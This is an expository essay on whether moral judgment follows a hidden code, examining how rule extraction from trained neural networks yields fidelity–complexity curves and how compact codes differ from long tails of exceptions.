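# Fidelity–complexity curves as evidence on whether moral judgment follows a hidden code

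## What separates a hidden moral code from no code at all?

Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether morality can be written down as a set of rules. A codification is a finite set of explicit rules that yields the verdict on each case from its description. One very short attempt is the utilitarian principle that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. The uncodifiability thesis is the claim that no codification captures what a competent moral judge knows. For most of the dispute's history, philosophers argued by example, with one proposing a rule and another describing a case in which it gave the wrong answer.

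Machine learning has added another kind of evidence. Engineers can train a neural network on cases that people have already judged. The network is a program that adjusts its internal weights until its outputs fit those examples, and it can then produce verdicts on new cases without having been given a moral rule. Researchers can search for explicit rules that reproduce those verdicts and count how many they need. If a handful is enough, the network has an opaque codification, which is a code that it follows in effect but that nobody has written out in readable form. If each additional rule accounts for only a few more cases, there may be no code to find, though the search could also fail for other reasons.

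### The uncodifiability thesis

Later writers still quote the thesis in the form McDowell (1979) gave it in *Virtue and Reason*. The paper starts from a kind person, who reliably does what kindness requires. One natural explanation is that this person knows a general principle, notices the facts of the situation and deduces what to do. McDowell replied that this explanation works only if the person's whole view of how to live can be stated as principles, which he found implausible for any reasonably adult outlook. He agreed with Aristotle that the best generalisations about conduct are true only for the most part. If people tried to write their view down as a code, however subtly, they would eventually meet a case where following the rules to the letter seemed wrong to them. This would not have to mean that they had changed their minds, because McDowell thought no universal formula could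 have expressed their view in the first place.

Much of the paper attacks an assumption behind the demand for a code, that anyone who judges consistently must be following a principle someone could formulate. McDowell borrowed Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who has learned to "add 2" and writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1000 fits both the ordinary understanding of the instruction and the deviant one. McDowell concluded that even in arithmetic, people agree on how to continue because they share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing, and that a rule in the mind adds nothing to this explanation.

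The argument removes a reason for expecting a moral code. It does not show that there is none, because its example, "add 2", is itself a formula, and McDowell accepted that one can deduce each step of the series from it. The case that no code exists rests on the claim that exceptions will keep turning up, which McDowell said should be obvious to an unprejudiced reader.

The thesis also depends on what vocabulary the rules may use. "Do what a kind person would do" is a short rule, but applying it requires already knowing what counts as kind. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, therefore states the thesis as the claim that nobody can spell out in finite terms how moral properties depend on nonmoral ones. Kind acts may share no nonmoral feature that would let someone without the concept of kindness recognize further examples. A serious test of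 the thesis thus needs case descriptions that do not already contain the verdict.

### Relevance that shifts with context

Moral particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, deny that moral thought depends on a supply of principles. Their main argument is the holism of reasons, the doctrine that a feature which counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. Its humour is often a reason to make it, but its offensiveness can cancel that reason, and a sombre mood that needs breaking can strengthen it. Similarly, illegality is normally a reason against an act, but a protester may break an intrusive law precisely because it is the law.

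Generalists, who defend principles, answer that changes in a feature's relevance may themselves follow rules. Kant can be read as holding that the happiness an act would bring counts in its favour when the categorical imperative permits the act, and otherwise counts for nothing. On this reading, the relevance of happiness depends on context, but a very short rule describes how. Holism therefore doesn't settle whether there is a code. If a few conditions consistently determine when each feature matters, the rules can state those conditions. Generalism becomes harder to defend if the list of conditions keeps growing, and we can try to measure how long that list is.

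### Why a trained network seems to challenge the thesis

People once argued against machine judgment on the grounds that moral judgment can't be codified. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) describes an "anti-codifiability objection" to autonomous weapons. The objection assumes that engineers would have to program such a weapon to replicate human moral judgment, which they couldn't do if no one can write that judgment down as rules. Training removes the need for anyone to write the rules.

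Philosophers have drawn opposite lessons from this. In *Rules*, Churchland takes neural networks as a model of moral skill without rules. He describes a relative who lost all use of language after a stroke and could no longer understand a rule, yet still comforted upset children and shared out pastries fairly. On his account, her moral knowledge lay in the tuned strengths of the connections between her brain cells. The example is good evidence that people need not consult rules, but some set of rules might still describe what they do. Speakers likewise hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical without thinking of any rule, yet grammar may still be governed by rules.

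One could also draw the opposite lesson, because a network is a finite procedure. It takes a description of a case, performs a fixed series of sums and returns a verdict. If its verdicts are good, a finite procedure has done what the uncodifiability thesis seems to rule out. McDowell's text contains part of a reply. He allowed that a physiological mechanism might give scientific grounds for predicting what a person will do next, and denied only that this is the same as the person's grasp of a rule. A list of weights is a mechanism of that sort. It contains no reasons, and nobody could learn from it what matters in a case. The weights would count against the thesis in an interesting way only if they carried out a shorter, more readable procedure.

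Guarini looked for something of that kind in *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013). His network classified brief stories in which Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, with one of six motives and various consequences. He trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267. It had only 24 hidden units between input and output. Dancy had suggested in 1999 that such networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules. Guarini found a good deal of order in his network's classifications. When he replaced the verb with a blank and kept the consequence "freedom from an imposed burden", the network classified the case as permissible. It classified killing as impermissible, both on its own and when done to gain that freedom. He concluded that each feature always pushed toward the same verdict, and that killing outweighed freedom when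 the two were combined. But Guarini had built the stories from eighteen phrases he chose himself, so they left out most of the complications of real cases.

### Fidelity, rule count and a broken promise

Asking a network to state its rules can't replace extracting them from its verdicts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models (2026)* cites work that found gaps between the abstract principles that language models state and the concrete judgments they make. To extract rules, a search program proposes explicit rules, compares their output with the network's verdicts and keeps the rules that match best.

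Suppose two networks, A and B, have each judged a large number of broken promises as wrong or not wrong. The program finds its rules using one batch of cases and tests them on a thousand others. Fidelity is the share of test cases on which the rules give the same verdict as the network. The figures below are invented.

| Rule count | Rule added | Fidelity to A | Fidelity to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breaking a promise is wrong | 78% | 78% |
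| 2 | unless keeping it would put someone in danger | 88% | 82% |
| 3 | unless the other person has released the promiser | 95% | 84% |
| 4 | unless the promiser gave it under threat | 98% | 85% |
| 5 | one further exception | 98% | 85.2% |
| 50 | forty-five more | 98% | 94.2% |

Plotting fidelity against rule count gives a fidelity–complexity curve. The curve for A climbs steeply and then reaches a plateau, because four rules reproduce nearly everything the network does with promises. The curve for B has a long tail. Each rule after the fourth corrects two cases in a thousand, and 58 cases are still wrong after fifty rules. A philosopher who had seen only the first four rows might have described both networks as having the same code, applied a little less strictly in B.

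The count depends on the rule language, meaning the features and logical forms the program may use in its rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* distinguishes two readings of "don't break your promises". On the absolute reading, every broken promise is wrong overall. On the contributory reading, a broken promise always counts against an act, but other features may outweigh it. The table uses absolute rules with exceptions. A network might excuse a broken promise whenever at least three of five mitigating facts are present. This takes one rule in a language that can add up the facts, but ten in a language that only allows rules of the form "if these three, then excused".

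### Three things a rule set can match

Fidelity measures how closely a set of rules matches a network's outputs. Most people who care about moral codes want to know whether moral judgment itself follows one, and it takes two further steps to get from the curve to that conclusion.

To draw conclusions about people from the curve, we first need to know how well the network's verdicts match theirs. Accuracy is the share of test cases on which a model gives the same verdict as the human labels. If a rule set has 95% fidelity to a network and the network has 90% accuracy, the rules agree with people on anything from 85% to 95% of cases, depending on how much the two sets of errors overlap. It also matters which cases the network gets wrong. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 language models a set of dilemmas, then varied the details by stating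 the benefit of breaking a moral rule, describing the suffering vividly, or turning a stranger into a relative. They also gave twenty of the scenarios to 132 people. GPT-4o-Mini agreed with people on 65% of the unmodified dilemmas, and a small open model, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, agreed on 35%. Yet when the benefit or the suffering changed, the small model's verdicts shifted more like people's than GPT-4o-Mini's did. People's verdicts shifted most when the stranger became a relative, while most models' verdicts shifted most when the benefit was stated. With only twenty scenarios, the individual correlations are rough. Still, the result makes a curve harder to interpret, because a network can agree with people on plain cases but make different exceptions, and the later part of the curve measures how well the rules capture the network's exceptions.

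A code that fits people's moral verdicts may not fit the correct ones. Delphi, a model built on a large collection of people's moral judgments called the Norm Bank, drew criticism on this point. According to *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)*, presenting it as a future source of moral judgment blurred the line between describing what people think and prescribing what they should do. The gap is wide for the uncodifiability thesis because McDowell's subject is a virtuous person, someone who gets things right, and he thought this very hard to achieve. A compact code for hurried annotators' labels could describe their shared habits without contradicting his claim. Likewise, many exceptions in those labels might reflect carelessness that a better judge would not show.

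Even if a set of rules gave every correct verdict, particularists could still deny that the rules explain why acts are right or wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* discusses the principle that killing is wrong except in self-defence. Where that principle and the features of the case support the same verdict, particularists still hold that the features, not the principle, make the act right or wrong. Comparing verdicts can provide evidence on whether a code exists, but it cannot settle whether the code explains anything.

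### What "no rule" can mean

The claim "there is no rule" is literally false for any finite set of cases, because a table that lists every case with its verdict counts as a rule. For the thousand broken promises, the table has a thousand rows and a fidelity of 100%.

Nearly all philosophers accept that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some nonmoral way. It follows that some enormous true generalisation links complete nonmoral descriptions to moral verdicts. Generalists and particularists both decline to call it a principle, because it is a long list of cases joined by "or", is full of irrelevant detail, and explains nothing. If it counted as a principle, generalism would be true by default.

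The absence of a rule must therefore mean one of two weaker things. It may mean that no description of the verdicts is much shorter than the table listing them. A thousand yes-or-no verdicts can be arranged in 2^1000 ways, but there are fewer than 2^100 descriptions shorter than 100 binary digits, so fewer than one arrangement in 2^900 has a description less than a tenth as long as its table. A short rule set that reproduces a network's verdicts is a real discovery, because an arbitrary table would almost never have one.

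Alternatively, it may mean that no description extends to new cases. The table doesn't extend, because it has no row for the thousand-and-first promise. A short rule can also fail if it fitted the first thousand by luck. A long record can succeed if one adds an instruction to judge each new case like the most similar old one, but that instruction requires a measure of similarity, and any code may be contained in that measure. McDowell's thesis is mainly about extension, since he objects that codes fail on the next case. No finite test can establish this for all future cases, as the pupil who went wrong at 1000 shows, but a test can measure how well a given set of rules does on cases that were not used to write it.

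Furlan makes the stronger claim that finite principles cannot capture every combination of nonmoral facts, because there are potentially infinitely many. But a finite rule such as "add 2" can cover infinitely many numbers, because the numbers differ in a regular way. His conclusion follows only if the moral differences between cases are irregular, and whether they are is the point in dispute.

### Why an extraction may fail

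Suppose, then, that a program has searched a network's verdicts and come back with a curve like B's. At least four explanations are available:

- There is no compact rule. The verdicts depend on so many features, in so many combinations, that every description is nearly as long as the table or breaks down on new cases. This is the reading that favours McDowell, so far as the network's verdicts are concerned.
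- There is a rule, but it is too long to be surveyable, that is, short and clear enough for a person to take in as a whole and check. Furlan reports an objection of this kind from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who holds that the arguments for uncodifiability show only the limits of human beings at formulating principles.
- There is a compact rule and the method missed it. The search may have stopped too early, or the rule language may lack a word that the rule needs. If no feature records whether the other person released the promiser, the third rule in the table cannot be written, and the program will patch the gap with dozens of substitutes.
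- The exceptions come from the data or the network. Annotators make slips, and a network trained on their labels may reproduce some of them. Networks also add irregularities of their own. Earlier studies found that trivial changes of formatting can alter a language model's moral verdict, and Sauter and Schirmer averaged sixty answers per scenario, across three phrasings and both orders of the options, to keep such effects out of their results.

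These can all be true at once. Of the 58 cases that fifty rules leave unexplained in network B, some may be annotators' mistakes and others may depend on a feature that nobody recorded. The fidelity score counts them all the same way.

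## How is a fidelity–complexity curve drawn from a trained network?

The curves for networks A and B came from invented figures. Drawing a real one takes six steps:

1. Fix the network. The researcher stops training and leaves the weights alone. The curve will describe this network only, since a second network trained on the same data may behave differently.
2. Fix the test cases, and set them aside until the rules are finished.
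3. Fix the rule language.
4. Extract rules that reproduce the network's verdicts. The human labels play no part here.
5. Cut the rules down to different sizes. The cheap way is to rank them and keep the first one, the first two and so on. The thorough way is to search again at every size, because the best set of three rules may not contain either rule from the best set of two.
6. Record the fidelity at each rule count and plot it.

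The fourth step takes most of the work, and researchers have been developing methods for it since 1988. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers and describes two main families of methods. Pedagogical methods derive rules only from the network's outputs. Decompositional methods work out what the units inside the network do and build the rules from that. A few "eclectic" methods combine the two.

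### Querying the network as a black box

The simplest pedagogical method replaces the human labels in the training data with the network's verdicts, then fits a decision tree to them. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions, and each path from the first question to a verdict is an if–then rule.

An ordinary tree-growing program soon runs short of examples, because every question divides the cases into smaller groups and the questions near the bottom of the tree rest on very few. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced a program called TREPAN that avoids this problem by using the trained network, which can give a verdict on any case, even one that nobody has recorded. Suppose TREPAN has reached the branch for promises given under threat to a relative, and the training data contain only four of them. It generates 996 more that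 meet the same conditions and collects the network's verdicts on all thousand before choosing the next question.

TREPAN also scores each branch to choose where the tree grows next. The score is the share of cases that reach the branch multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch that receives 30% of cases and disagrees with the network on 10% of them scores 0.03, while one that receives 2% and disagrees on half of them scores 0.01. Because the tree grows one question at a time, with the highest-scoring branch extended first, measuring fidelity after each question produces a fidelity–complexity curve.

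The questions may test whether at least *m* of *n* conditions hold, as in the rule that excuses a broken promise given any three of five mitigating facts. Craven and Shavlik tried the program on four tasks, including diagnosing heart disease and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. They capped the trees at 15 questions, and the trees averaged 9 to 12. Fidelity ranged from 85.7% on a DNA task to 95.9% on the voting task.

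### Taking the weights apart

Decompositional methods start from the weights. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, explain theirs with a tiny network that decides whether a tomato is ripe. The tomato is red or yellow, and small, medium or big. Each of these five words stands for 1 if it describes the tomato and 0 if it doesn't. The network has two hidden units:

- n₁ = ReLU(4·red + 1·yellow + 1·small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)
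- n₂ = ReLU(3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The network classifies the tomato as ripe when n₁ + n₂ − 1 is zero or more. There are only six kinds of tomato, so we can check them all:

| Tomato | n₁ | n₂ | n₁ + n₂ − 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, small | 0 | 0 | −1 | not ripe |
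| red, medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | ripe |
| red, big | 1 | 1 | 1 | ripe |
| yellow, small | 0 | 0 | −1 | not ripe |
| yellow, medium | 0 | 0 | −1 | not ripe |
| yellow, big | 0 | 0 | −1 | not ripe |

Two rules reproduce the network's verdicts exactly. One says that a red, medium tomato is ripe, and the other that a red, big tomato is ripe. Every other kind is unripe by default. The curve has three points. With no rules, the default verdict agrees with the network on four of the six kinds, or 67%. One rule raises agreement to 83%, and two raise it to 100%.

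NN2Rules produces the same list without trying every tomato. Every tomato has exactly one colour and one size, so the formula for n₁ simplifies to ReLU(3·red + medium + big − 3), which is zero for any yellow tomato. In general, a ReLU unit is either off or passes on a weighted sum of its inputs. The program finds which combinations of features switch on each unit in the first layer, combines these conditions to determine when each unit in the second layer is on, and continues layer by layer to the output.

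Combining conditions can be very slow, so NN2Rules uses a shortcut. Every rule must mention the features in a fixed order, starting with the first. Two rules are then compatible only if the shorter one matches the beginning of the longer one, which is quick to check. Lal and Mithal acknowledge that the fixed order breaks rules into fragments. For example, if every big tomato were ripe, whatever its colour, NN2Rules would need one rule for red and big and another for yellow and big. The resulting list is exact, but a shorter exact list may exist.

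### Four small networks turned into exact lists

Lal and Mithal then ran the method on four standard data sets. None concerns morality, but they are useful for calibration because the full list matches the network by construction, so any loss of fidelity must come from shortening the list. The Adult Income task uses nine facts from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The others concern whether women in a 1987 Indonesian survey used contraception, whether a nursery school admitted a child, and whether a car was acceptable to a buyer.

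Each network had two hidden layers, with six and three units. Lal and Mithal extracted the rules for positive verdicts and ranked them by support, the number of training cases to which a rule applies. They then made a shorter list by dropping every rule with no support.

| Data set | Weights and biases in the network | Rules in the exact list | Rules in the shorter list | Fidelity of the shorter list | Its fidelity where the network is wrong |
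|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 277 | 12,802 | 553 | 0.992 | 0.982 |
| Contraception | 199 | 2,064 | 134 | 0.959 | 0.933 |
| Nursery | 193 | 280 | 242 | 0.985 | 0.531 |
| Cars | 157 | 182 | 163 | 0.945 | 0.538 |

The number of weights and biases depends on the number of categories in each data set. The nine Adult features have 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 14, 2, 8 and 2 categories, which makes 41 inputs. Connecting these inputs to the six units in the first layer takes 246 weights and 6 biases. The second layer adds 18 weights and 3 biases, and the output unit adds 3 weights and 1 bias, for a total of 277 weights and biases.

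A network that fits into 277 numbers becomes a list of 12,802 rules, about 46 for every number. The comparison is rough, because a weight can have many digits and a rule can name up to nine categories. Still, a short calculation can produce a very long rule list, because the network adds up weighted features and it can take many if–then rules to express a sum.

The shorter list is also less of a summary than it looks, because on Adult Income 12,249 of the 12,802 rules apply to nobody in the training data. The nine features allow 108,864 different descriptions of a person, and the network classifies all of them, but the training data contain only 1,793 distinct descriptions with a positive label. Whether it takes 553 rules or 12,802 to describe this network depends on whether we care about people in a census or everyone we could describe. The same question would arise for a network trained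 on moral verdicts. Philosophers' counterexamples often describe situations that hardly anyone has met, and ranking rules by support would discard the rules for such situations first.

### What the average hides

The last column of the table gives fidelity on the test cases where the network's verdict differs from the correct label. On Nursery, the shorter list matches the network on 98.5% of all test cases but on only 53.1% of the cases the network gets wrong.

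The network gets about 12 of every thousand Nursery cases wrong. The shorter list disagrees with the network on 15 of every thousand, including five or six of those 12. It therefore disagrees with the network on nearly half of the network's mistakes and about 1% of the other cases. The counts are small. The published fractions are consistent with the list matching the network on 17 of 32 mistakes on Nursery and 7 of 13 on Cars. The Cars figure could easily have been quite different, but the gap on Nursery is far too large to be chance.

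Lal and Mithal suggest that networks make mistakes where the training data are thin or noisy, so a method that uses those data to choose its rules will also do badly there. They also tested a simplified TREPAN, a tree fitted to the network's verdicts on the training cases. On Nursery, its overall fidelity was 98.4%, almost the same as the shorter list's, but it matched the network on 87.5% of the network's mistakes. Two rule sets can therefore have nearly the same height on a curve but differ greatly in how often they reproduce the network's mistakes.

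How much this matters depends on what the curve is for. Someone who wants rules that agree with people may not mind losing the network's mistakes, since rules that depart from the network in those cases match the labels. But for finding out which code the network follows, the mistakes are part of the evidence. A network that always misjudges promises given under threat has a rule about threats, even if the rule is bad. It would be sensible to plot a second curve for the cases where the network and the labels disagree.

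### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

TREPAN is now used mainly as a benchmark. *CORTEX* (2025) describes a newer method for extracting rules and trees and compares it with TREPAN on the number and length of the rules. On a credit data set, the newer method produced 12 rules on average.

Decompositional methods scaled poorly to deeper networks. DeepRED and a faster version, REM-D, work backwards from the output, replacing each condition on a hidden unit with rules about the layer before it. If a rule has three conditions and each expands into ten rules, there are a thousand combinations, and the next layer multiplies them again. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) avoids this growth with a method called ECLAIRE, which finds rules that link each hidden layer directly to the final verdict, then translates each rule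 as a whole into the input features.

The number of rules needed to reach a given fidelity can depend heavily on the extraction method. *Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with published results for a data set of telescope signals. DeepRED needed 5,143 rules on average, REM-D 3,617 and ECLAIRE 396, all for a fidelity of about 89%. DeepRED's count had a standard deviation of 9,799 across five splits of the same data, so a single run would be weak evidence of how many rules the task requires.

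Gamal El-Din and colleagues reached 91.8% with 44 rules, but part of that improvement comes from changing the problem. They extracted their rules from a different network, whose units have a shape that makes them easier to divide into rules. A single condition in their rules can use a weighted combination of up to three features. A small decision tree handles the cases that no rule covers, and the rule count appears to exclude it.

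Black-box methods have moved from growing trees to searching for whole rule sets. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) evolves a population of 100 rule sets over 200 generations, mixing and altering the ones that agree best with the network. The search can also reward brevity, in which case it keeps every rule set that no other beats on both agreement and length. These sets directly form a fidelity–complexity curve.

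In one heart-disease experiment, rewarding brevity shrank the average rule set from 132 conditions to 7, while accuracy against the true diagnoses fell from 90.0% to 89.3%. Nearly all of the longer set's length came from searching without that reward. A long rule set is therefore weak evidence of a complicated network unless the search also rewarded brevity.

No search of this kind is guaranteed to find the best rules. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that exact solvers, which find provably optimal small trees and rule lists, could run on a network's outputs instead of human labels. This would give the highest possible curve for a fixed rule language and a fixed batch of cases.

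Some papers report accuracy rather than fidelity, so it is worth checking which score a paper gives. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) treats closeness in accuracy as a sign of fidelity, for example between a network that is right on 96.3% of cases and rules that are right on 94%. With those figures, fidelity could be as low as 90.3% if the network and the rules err on different cases. Kodavanti and colleagues evolve their rules for fidelity but report accuracy.

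Networks that judge moral cases usually read them as text, and decompositional methods have so far been of little use on such networks. Gamal El-Din and colleagues used their special units to compress a small language model, but warned that rules extracted from its internal representations would be hard to interpret. Querying works regardless of the network's internal structure, as long as someone can describe the cases in features that the rules can use.

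### Choices that change how a curve looks

A researcher can correctly draw quite different curves from the same network, depending on the choices they make. The most obvious choice is what to count on the horizontal axis. NeuroRule counts conditions. Qiao, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, add the number of rules to the number of conditions. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, use the average number of questions a case passes through before getting a verdict.

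The choice of complexity measure can make a large difference. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, drew some of the earliest curves of this kind, for trees of up to 31 questions. On a task of recognising certain DNA sequences, TREPAN's trees averaged 11.7 questions, against 7.0 for an ordinary tree program trained on the labels. But each of TREPAN's questions could list many conditions. Measured by references to features, its trees averaged 105.5, while the ordinary trees still averaged 7.0. Craven warned that plotting trees by their number of questions does not control for their overall complexity.

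The scale of the complexity axis also matters. Lal and Mithal plot fidelity against the percentage of the exact list, and Adult Income has the steepest of their four curves. Its shorter list has 553 rules, only 4% of the total, whereas the shorter list for Cars has 163, or 90%. But 20% of the Adult list is 2,560 rules, and 20% of the Cars list is 36. If the axis counted rules instead, the Cars curve would reach 100% after 182 rules, when the Adult curve still had more than 12,000 to go. A percentage axis makes a network look simple if its full list contains many rules that almost never apply. Whether a compact code exists depends on the absolute number of rules.

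Fidelity also depends on the mix of test cases. With one tomato of each kind, the rule "red and big means ripe" raises fidelity from 67% to 83%. In a crate of a hundred with 60 red, big ones and 10 red, medium ones, it raises fidelity from 30% to 90%, even though the network and the rules are the same. Craven observed a smaller effect with a network that controlled lifts. The fidelity of a single extracted tree was 89.4% when all the passengers were travelling down and 91.9% when many were also going up.

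The cases a program uses to find its rules have a similar influence. TREPAN makes up cases by drawing the value of each feature more or less separately, which can yield combinations that never occur. On a task of diagnosing telephone faults, where many features depend on one another, Craven got 89.3% fidelity with made-up cases and more than 95% without them. The made-up cases helped on three other tasks. When Kodavanti and colleagues extracted rules from random inputs alone, accuracy on real cases fell, in one breast-cancer experiment from 93.8% to 88.3%. They suspect that the rules were partly fitted to regions where the network had little training data and classified cases poorly. Randomly assembled moral dilemmas could have the same effect.

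A curve also depends on how the researcher turns a network's output into a verdict. Craven took a network that predicted the size of the next day's change in the dollar–mark exchange rate and used TREPAN to extract a decision tree that predicted only whether the rate would go up or down. The tree's first question brought fidelity to nearly 80%, and further questions added almost nothing. Many of the network's predictions were close to zero, where a tiny difference turns "up" into "down". But trading on the tree's predictions earned almost the same profit as trading on the network's, so the tree had captured the larger movements. The same problem arises when a moral network rates one act 51% likely to be wrong and another 49%, because a yes-or-no score treats these as opposite verdicts. Measuring fidelity separately for confident verdicts and near-ties would show whether near-ties cause a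 low plateau.

Finally, a curve needs a starting point. Lal and Mithal start theirs with no rules and a negative verdict on every case, which shows how much agreement a constant answer achieves. In the promise example, every case is a broken promise, so the first rule, "breaking a promise is wrong", always gives the same verdict. Its 78% fidelity is therefore the score of a constant answer, which leaves 22 percentage points to explain. Four rules explain 20 of them for network A, or 91%, and fifty rules explain 16.2 of them for network B, or 74%. The networks differ by about 17 percentage points on this scale, compared with 3.8 in raw fidelity. If the network had condemned 95% of the test cases, a rule that condemned everything would have scored 95% without any exceptions being extracted.

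## What curve would a compact rule produce, and what curve many exceptions?

Suppose a researcher has made all these choices sensibly and drawn the best curve the rule language allows. To interpret it, we need to know what curves a compact code and many exceptions would each produce.

A simple model gives a first answer. Rank the rules by how many cases each one settles. Rule *i* correctly settles a share pᵢ of all cases, no two rules settle the same case, and the shares add up to 1. The error after *k* rules is the share of cases on which the rules still disagree with the network. It equals the sum of the shares that remain:

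error after k rules = pₖ₊₁ + pₖ₊₂ + pₖ₊₃ + …

The shape of the curve depends on how fast the shares shrink.

### Three ways for the shares to shrink

Suppose each rule settles half as many cases as the one before, with shares pᵢ = 2^-i, or 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on. The remaining rules together cover as many cases as the last rule did, so the error after *k* rules is 2^-k. It falls below 1% at seven rules and below 0.1% at ten.

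Now suppose the shares shrink with the square of the rule's rank, so that pᵢ = 0.608/i², where the 0.608 makes the shares add up to 1. The error after *k* rules is the sum of the remaining shares, which is close to the area under the curve 0.608/x² beyond *k*, or about 0.608/k. It takes 61 rules to bring the error down to 1% and 608 to bring it to 0.1%.

If the shares shrink more slowly still, with pᵢ = 0.383/i^1.5, the error after *k* rules is about 0.766/√k. Reducing the error to 1% then takes about 5,900 rules, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 590,000.

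| Rule count | Fidelity, halving shares | Fidelity, shares like 1/i² | Fidelity, shares like 1/i^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60.8% | 38.3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 94.2% | 76.4% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 99.4% | 92.4% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 99.94% | 97.6% |

It is hard to predict a curve's tail from its start. The 1/i² curve has less error than the halving curve after one rule, and still slightly less after two, but from then on the halving curve falls much faster. Halving the error takes one more rule on the halving curve, twice as many rules on the 1/i² curve and four times as many on the 1/i^1.5 curve. If we plot error against rule count on two logarithmic axes, the two slow curves become nearly straight lines, while the halving curve bends downward ever more steeply.

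None of these three lists of rules ends. In the halving list, each exception is half as common as the last, so the curve could reach 99.9% after ten rules even if McDowell is right that exceptions will always keep turning up. Conversely, cutting the slowest list off at rule 590,000 would produce a finite code. The curve measures how much the exceptions matter in practice, not whether they run out.

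A compact code need not produce an early plateau either. Twenty rules that each settle 5% of cases give a straight line up to 100%. After ten rules, the line is at 50%, well below the slowest-rising curve in the table.

Similar arithmetic applies to learning. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyses a learner that memorises every item it meets and fails only on new ones. For the three sets of shares above, Hutter's formula implies that this learner needs about 140, 4,800 and 830,000 examples to reach 1% error. Real networks generalise instead of memorising, but their error can still follow the same pattern. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) reports on deep networks trained to classify artificial data generated from a hierarchy of rules. When all the rules were equally common, the error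 stayed high and then dropped steeply. When the frequencies of some rules followed a power law like the last two in the table, the error eventually fell at the slow rate that Hutter's formula predicts.

These curves are plotted against the number of training examples rather than the number of rules, but they still matter for rule extraction. A network trained on too few examples may never be shown the rare exceptions and may apply the common rules to them instead. Its fidelity–complexity curve would then level off earlier than one for the people who supplied the labels.

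### What a finite test set misses

Suppose a set of rules matches the network on all 1,000 test cases. If the true error rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no mismatches would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. We can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is 3 divided by the number of cases. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug-safety specialists also use the rule, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* recommends it for estimating how common a side effect could still be when it has not appeared in a trial.

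If the i-th rule's share of cases is proportional to 1/i², the error falls to 0.3% after 203 rules. A test without disagreements is therefore compatible with a list that has infinitely many rules left after the first 203. Lowering the upper limit on the error rate to 0.01% would take 30,000 cases without a disagreement.

The rules in the tail are also hard to detect individually. On the same curve, the 25th rule settles about one case in a thousand, and all the later rules together settle about 24. Most of those 24 cases fall under different rules, so a researcher with 1,000 test cases would see about two dozen oddities with little in common, even though a rule accounts for each of them.

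### When a rule pays for itself

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, uses compression to decide whether another rule is worth adding. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the basic version, which is to choose the hypothesis H that minimises L(H) + L(D|H). Here L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number needed to write down the data with the hypothesis's help. If the hypothesis predicts most of the data, only its errors need writing down. *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists* (2019) applies the same sum to rules, adding the bits needed for the rule list to the bits needed for the labels once the rules are known.

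Suppose we have 10,000 cases with yes-or-no verdicts. Correcting one mistake means identifying one case out of 10,000, which takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. A 60-bit rule that corrects four cases replaces 53 bits of listed exceptions and so makes the full description longer, while one that corrects five replaces 66 bits and makes it shorter. If we keep only the rules that shorten the description, we would keep 10 from the halving list, leaving 0.1% of cases to list as exceptions; 34 from the 1/i² list, leaving 1.8%; and 83 from the 1/i^1.5 list, leaving 8.4%.

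The flat price of 13.3 bits is too high for a long list of exceptions, because it also pays for the order in which they appear, which doesn't matter. There are about 2^1410 ways to choose 200 exceptions from 10,000 cases, so 1,410 bits are enough to identify all 200, or about 7 bits each. With this cheaper method, we can compare the invented networks A and B from the broken-promise example, scaled up to 10,000 cases:

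| Rule set | Bits for the rules | Exceptions | Bits for the exceptions | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 4 rules | 240 | 200 | 1,410 | 1,650 |
| B, 4 rules | 240 | 1,500 | 6,090 | 6,330 |
| B, 50 rules | 3,000 | 580 | 3,190 | 6,190 |

A plain list of the verdicts takes 10,000 bits. Four rules shorten the description of network A's verdicts to about a sixth of that, and network B's to a little over three-fifths. The 46 extra rules for network B barely change the total. If each rule took 64 bits instead of 60, adding them would make the description longer.

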